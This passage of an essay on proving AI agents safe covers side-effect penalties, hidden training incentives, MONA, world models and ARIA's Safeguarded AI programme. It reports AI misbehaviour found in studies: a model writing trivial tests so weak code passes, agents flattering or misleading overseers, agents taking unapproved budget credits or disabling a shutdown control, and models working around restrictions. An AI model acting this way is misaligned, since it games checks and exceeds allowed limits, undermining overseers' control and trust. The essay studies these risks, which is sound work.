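- **Policy baseline:** simulate how Z would develop if the agent followed a policy that the designers trust.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how Z usually changes by itself.
- **Fixed state:** keep Z at its present value.

The policy baseline is the most principled but requires a simulator. Beyond a single step, designers cannot identify the effects the method needs from experiments alone, so they have to add assumptions about how the world works.

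The method can also make an agent act on predictions that it could know to be false. In the petrol station example, the station gains from a price cut only if its rival responds slowly. If the designers treat the rival's response as delicate, the program must plan as if the rival were still slow. It then cuts the price, the rival matches the cut at once, and the station earns less than before. Drivers benefit, but the owner may switch the program off. Farquhar and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that a low return is not a mistake, since the reward never included everything the designers cared about.

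Another drawback is that the agent gets no credit for good changes, such as teaching a junior doctor to spot flat polyps. The method is meant for cases where a hospital can't say which changes are good or can't measure them reliably. If it can do both, it can reward those changes and leave the skill unprotected.

### Training methods that expose a hidden incentive

A diagram of the objective may miss an incentive that comes from the training method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this for programs that cause auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that they change their own future inputs. A recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a program behaves as though the incentive did not exist,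 and revealed if the program would learn to act on it, given enough ability and training.

Two simple tests check whether a program ignores the future when it should. In the first, the program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict at the next step. In the second, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts one point from the next. The agent is supposed to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up current reward to improve its future environment.

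Ordinary learning methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, but large populations often failed. A learner that happens to cooperate makes its own future rounds easier, scores well at the next comparison and gets copied.

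A second method of tuning the learners from outside also revealed the incentive, but only when it compared results over more than one step. More surprisingly, Q-learning, a common method, sometimes failed without any outer process. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

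If developers chose between versions of the polyp detector by comparing aided and unaided examinations, they would be such an outer process, even if each version were a fixed program.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learning, although small populations with frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

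The remedy did not work in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see and come back more often if they like their recommendations. Population-based training made recommendations more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

Farquhar and colleagues later ran path-specific objectives in the same simulation, treating users' interests as delicate. All three kinds of default slowed the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, because even random recommendations caused it. They also suggest that context swapping failed because it reduces drift only at first, by slowing learning. It eventually makes the recommender more accurate, and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

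Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since people should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments. Wherever E describes what people think, this is a reason to choose the duty not to profit over the duty to maintain E.

### Tests on language-model agents

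Language models also change their own inputs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a chat model and its user as a system in which each influences the other, and cites laboratory evidence that users change how they write prompts and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. A test that replays a fixed list of prompts can't detect these changes.

The closest extension of control incentives to these models is a training method from Google DeepMind, described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method rewards an agent only for its current step, and adds a score from an overseer who judges how useful that step will be later. The overseer must give this score without seeing the outcome. The paper uses the path test to prove that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas under ordinary reinforcement learning it has an incentive on all of them.

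In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward relied on the assumption that the tests represented the problem well. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, so almost any code could pass. This model earned a high measured reward, but its code did poorly on separate, better tests. A model trained with MONA instead earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

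Under MONA, an agent can still gain from a single bad step, such as a flattering answer, and still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The researchers also found that the protection could fail if the overseer's score depended on results. The agent also will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The researchers accept this limitation for future systems that people can't supervise well, but they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

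*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a benchmark of what finished agents do when changing their surroundings would help them. Ten models attempted seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget credits without approval or disabling a control that would shut the machine down. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

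Most of these agents usually left the organisation's rules and controls alone, but they were more likely to interfere when nothing else would complete the task. The tasks were short and took place in simulated workspaces, and the scores do not show why an agent acted as it did. The benchmark does include a useful experimental control for the duty not to profit. Two versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it helps in only one of them, so researchers can separate the effect of the shortcut's usefulness from the effect of permission.

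Current products often protect against side effects more simply than any of the formal methods do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and a widely used protocol in which software tools carry purely advisory labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Neither measure would do much to protect E3, because an agent could wear down a doctor's attention through thousands of marks, none of them destructive.

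### Drawing the diagram

All of these methods except the simplest require knowledge of what affects what. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone must know the causal relationships before using the path test, that the test cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. They reply that many of the arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective. This is true of the arrow from C to the reward in the polyp example, since the hospital wrote the formula. But whether needless alarms tire doctors is a question about people, and an engineer who left out that arrow would conclude that the agent had no incentive to control the doctors' attention.

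Language models could draw causal influence diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), an agent draws one of its task, consults it before acting and revises it afterwards. People can inspect the diagram, but the agent's objective stays the same.

Such models can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models by having each write formal models of nine simple games, three times per game. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference. The main error was adding structure that the reference didn't have. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two people can reasonably describe the same game in more or less detail. But a side-effect penalty calculated from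 a model with the wrong states or actions would penalise the wrong things.

Engineers might instead recover the diagram from the agent's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep choosing well when somebody alters parts of their environment. Under certain conditions, such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of the environment, and the model is exact if the choices are always optimal. For the polyp detector, engineers would vary the doctor's attention in a simulator and see whether the agent changed its marking. The theorem covers only the parts of the environment that affect the agent's utility. If the agent's marking gave doctors headaches that did not affect its reward, they would not appear in the recovered diagram.

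## Whether a proof can rest on facts the agent could change

All of these duties depend on facts about how people react to the agent, and the agent may be able to change those facts too. A sceptic could conclude that engineers can never trust a satisfaction argument about a capable agent. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A satisfaction argument secures R only if E is true while the agent runs.
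2. Engineers have to establish E before they know how the agent will behave.
3. If E concerns people or institutions and is strong enough to yield R, a capable agent could make it false by some behaviour open to it.
4. S does not rule that behaviour out.

The sceptic concludes that no such argument is sound.

This slightly overstates the result. An argument is sound if its reasoning is valid and its premises are true, and an agent that could make E false may never do so. Suppose a polyp detector is free to mark every faint suspicion but marks cautiously for as long as the hospital uses it. E3, the assumption that the doctor finds at least half of the polyps the tool misses, may then stay true, in which case the argument was sound all along. The four premises support only the weaker conclusion that nobody could have known this in advance, which is still a serious problem for a hospital deciding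 whether to install the tool.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because if E is false, the argument gives no reason to expect R to hold, though R may still hold by luck. The other three premises are open to challenge.

### Checking a plan before it takes effect

Engineers can avoid guessing how an agent will behave by describing what would follow from each action it might take. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, base a family of safety methods on this idea. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

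- **The world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **The safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** shows how far the AI meets the safety specification, relative to the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The world model corresponds to E and the safety specification to R. In the formal definition, a world model is a function

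m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions and O is the set of observations the AI can receive. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the AI's observation. The set can contain several distributions because the engineers may not know which is right.

The definition also sets three criteria. The safety specification should express which risks society accepts, the verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, and the world model should cover every potential future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the safety specification. Where feasible, the world model should also over-approximate these effects by allowing for more outcomes than can really occur, so that a proof covering all of them also covers the real one.

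A world model of this kind is a response model, which predicts how the world will respond to an action, so engineers can write it without knowing which action the agent will choose. The verifier must approve the agent's proposed output before it reaches the world, so the proposed behaviour is known by the time anyone relies on the proof. If the model's predictions are correct, this rebuts the premise that engineers must establish E without knowing how the agent will behave.

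Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how a prediction about people can fail, although they use it to criticise testing, not their own method. If an automated vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate in similar conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But once human drivers are used to such vehicles, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate may no longer hold.

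A world model based on the first month's traffic would have the same fault. The third criterion forbids such a model, since drivers' adaptation is a relevant future effect. But the verifier can't enforce the criterion, because it only checks the agent against the model. If the engineers left out drivers' adaptation, the proof would still succeed, with no sign of the omission.

### Revising the facts while the agent works

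Engineers could also keep correcting E during operation. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, adapts Jackson's later work to agents built on language models, and writes K, for domain knowledge, where Jackson writes E. Park argues that nobody can fix an agent's specification at design time, because requests such as "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week" are incomplete. The agent therefore works in a loop:

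- **Act:** it combines the request with what it knows, such as the company's travel rules, to form a specification for that moment, and carries it out.
- **Verify:** it checks what happened, for example by looking for a ticket in the user's email, and may ask a person to confirm the result.
- **Refine:** it adds the confirmed result to its knowledge for the next round.

Park writes the new satisfaction argument as

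lim {Sₜ, Kₜ₊₁} ⊢ R, as t approaches T

Sₜ is the specification at time t, Kₜ₊₁ is the knowledge confirmed afterwards, and T is the end of the task. The idea is that the agent comes closer to satisfying R as its verified knowledge grows.

The loop can catch a false assumption only after the agent has acted on it. If that action were irreversible, the agent would discover its mistake only after causing harm. The delay does little harm in Park's travel example, because the agent makes provisional bookings and the user approves the final itinerary. In a second example, an agent that supervises factory equipment is allowed to stop a machine without approval but needs a manager's permission to restart it. An unnecessary stop usually only reduces production, while an unwise restart could injure someone. Until the first check, both examples rely for safety on limiting what the agent may do without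 approval.

The polyp detector is a harder case because nobody is alerted when a polyp is missed. The hospital would have to pay a second doctor to review recordings. That reviewer would need roughly 100 polyps that the tool had missed to tell a fall in the first doctor's detection rate from 50% to 40% apart from chance. If the tool misses a fifth of all polyps, about 500 polyps would have to come into view to provide those 100. By then, the first doctor would have missed about 60 of the 100 unmarked polyps, ten more than E3 allows.

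Park calls the formula a proof, but does not derive the convergence from any properties of the agent or its environment. Convergence is doubtful if the agent's actions change the facts it is learning. When staff reacted strongly to the hospital's forecasts of how long patients would stay, each retraining moved the forecast further away, even though the records were correct. The agent's supervisors may change too. A manager who has grown used to approving reports without reading them would confirm mistakes as knowledge, and Park's agent would reuse those mistakes in later tasks. Both of Park's examples are conceptual, and Park is looking for partners to test the method in industry.

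### What caution costs

Whether a capable agent could falsify any useful E about people depends on how strong E's assumptions must be. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an accurate and easily understood model of human behaviour. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to show that the safety specification holds for all of them. If the set is large enough, nothing the agent does can push people outside it.

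The polyp detector shows what this costs. R is that the doctor finds at least 90% of the polyps in view, and the last column gives the lowest total the model allows:

| Marking style | Polyps marked | Marked polyps the doctor recognises | Unmarked polyps the doctor finds | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | All | Exactly 50% | 90% |
| Cautious | 80% | All | 40% to 60% | 88% |
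| Every faint suspicion | 90% | All | 0% to 100% | 90% |
| Every faint suspicion | 90% | 90% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 81% |

If the tool marks cautiously, the engineers cannot prove R once they allow for a little uncertainty about the doctor, even if the tool would have met R. If it marks every faint suspicion, they can drop E3, because the tool then marks 90% of polyps by itself. They still have to assume that the doctor recognises every marked polyp, and constant false alarms could make that false. Any proof of R needs some assumption about the doctor, because R is about what the doctor finds.

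A verifier that allows for everything people might do may therefore reject almost every plan except doing nothing. A defender of the method could reply that many useful tasks need very little from people. Engineers need to assume far less about people when a robot installs solar panels and speaks only from a fixed script than when they build a general assistant.

### Physics and restricted access

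Some requirements need almost no assumptions about people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places or for a limited time. Proofs about these devices would rest mainly on chemistry and electronics, and an agent cannot change the physical laws that govern them.

An agent may still be able to change physical facts that are not laws. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. The hardware obeyed the laws of physics but did not behave as the proof assumed. They add that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws alone.

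Engineers can also limit what an agent can do. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that can interact only with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and only to add proved facts to a library. It is hard to see how such an AI could change a doctor's habits.

If engineers restrict the agent to protect the assumptions behind a proof, the proof also depends on that restriction. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use. Engineers therefore have to include the restriction among their assumptions and test it against the agent. A restriction strict enough to protect every assumption would stop a general assistant from being useful, because its job is to talk to people and use their accounts.

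### Ruling the behaviour out

The sceptic's last premise is that S permits the behaviour that would make E false. Engineers can add a duty to maintain E, a duty not to break it, or a duty not to profit from changing it. But "Do not tire the doctor" is not a specification by Jackson and Zave's rules, because the doctor's tiredness is not a phenomenon shared between the machine and its environment. It is another requirement, and engineers need further facts to turn it into something a programmer can implement.

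Suppose trials show that doctors keep finding half of the unmarked polyps as long as the tool makes no more than eight marks per examination. S can then limit the tool to eight marks per examination, which the machine can count. This rules out constant marking, but the agent might still tire the doctor in a way the trials did not cover, for example by saving all eight marks for the most difficult moments.

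A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the agent may only choose among a few marking styles that the hospital has tested, S excludes everything else, including methods nobody has imagined. The premise that S permits the harmful behaviour is then false, so the sceptic's argument fails for this agent. The engineers must still show that the machine obeys S and that the trials remain a good guide to what doctors will do. They also give up most of the benefit of an agent that chooses its own actions.

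### The case against provable safety

The case against provable safety is strongest when an agent has broad access and the requirement R depends on people. A proof about such an agent moves all the doubt to the world model, and models of people are among the least reliable. The agent may also change both what people do and how they respond to it.

A model can predict well and still be a poor basis for a safety argument. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) describes a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Engineers also need to know how safety would change if visibility or the vehicle's sensors got worse, which is a causal question. Zou adds that many models do not represent their operating assumptions explicitly, so engineers cannot use them to check directly whether those assumptions still hold.

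*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, notes that a model used to evaluate an agent must also be sufficiently independent of that agent to be good evidence. If both learned from the same data, they may make the same mistakes, and the model would then approve plans it should reject.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that engineers can include their uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

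(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. This is an honest way to report uncertainty, but ε has to apply to the plans the agent proposes. If the model is wrong about one plan in 1,000 and the agent searches through 10,000, about ten plans will have false predictions. If those predictions are too favourable, the agent is likely to propose one of those ten plans.

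Another reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must live in a world predictable enough to model. This is plausible, but the AI may have an accurate model that the people checking it lack. The AI might also make people more predictable by limiting what they can do, and a requirement that protects people's freedom would forbid plans that do this.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The results of the million test miles depend on other drivers' habits as much as a proof would, but a test report may not mention those habits. A regulator can challenge an assumption that the developer has written down. This is a good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to testing alone, but it does not show that the assumptions will stay true or that the result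 should be called a guarantee.

They would also monitor the AI in operation and disable it if observations conflict with the world model. Nobody can safely switch off a moving car's controller, so an automated vehicle would have a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions about the road and has fewer safety rules to follow. Developers could also deploy an AI for a limited period and verify it again before renewing its permission, which keeps n small. These measures work best when a failed assumption quickly shows up in something the monitor can observe, such as a driver cutting in, and less well when people change slowly, like the doctor in the polyp example.

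### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. When the programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

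ARIA has since changed the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected. The programme therefore stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI, since many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its current director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann also reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and verification. The first application is cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still showed its funding as open in December 2026.

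Cybersecurity is a favourable place to start because a proof about an operating system's core depends on what the processor does with each instruction, and hardly at all on people's habits. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified core that withstood sustained attacks when testers targeted real systems running it, including a manned helicopter. The programme hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where people's reactions matter more.

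Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to expose hidden assumptions and to check the world model against observations during operation. But its first demonstrations are unlikely to show whether a world model can stay accurate as people adapt to the AI.

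### Who has to keep a fact true

The sceptic's argument assumes that everything in E must be beyond the agent's reach. Jackson's account of mood suggests another reading of E. The environment guarantees the indicative statements and the machine guarantees the optative ones, so a statement's mood marks who has to guarantee it, not whether it can change. Putting E3 in E would then mean that somebody other than the machine has to keep the doctor attentive.

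This reading fits E3 better than it fits a law of nature, which no one has to maintain. The reading also lets engineers divide responsibility for a fact that depends on both the machine and the hospital. In the eight-mark example, the machine guarantees that it makes no more than eight marks per examination, and the hospital guarantees that a doctor who sees no more than eight marks still finds half of the unmarked polyps. If doctors find fewer than half, an investigator can first count the marks and then look at the doctors' workload and training.

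Park comes close to this view when discussing accountability. When an agent makes a mistake, Park would ask whether its managers gave it enough context, correct knowledge and clear criteria for success, rather than blame the model. This gives people a reason to keep checking E after installation. But this standard could be unfair to managers if the agent made their knowledge out of date in a way they could not have foreseen.

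Someone made responsible for keeping a fact true may not be able to do so. A hospital might promise to preserve its doctors' skill by having them do half of their examinations without the tool. The Polish doctors did roughly this, and their unaided detection rate still fell, though the tool may not have been the cause. The agent may also influence the person responsible. If the head of department learns about doctors' attention only from the agent's reports, the hospital's guarantee is no more reliable than those reports.

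An assumption is suspect if nobody is responsible for keeping it true, unless it is a law of nature. For example, no petrol station had a duty to respond slowly to its rivals' price cuts, and stations stood to earn more by matching the cuts at once.
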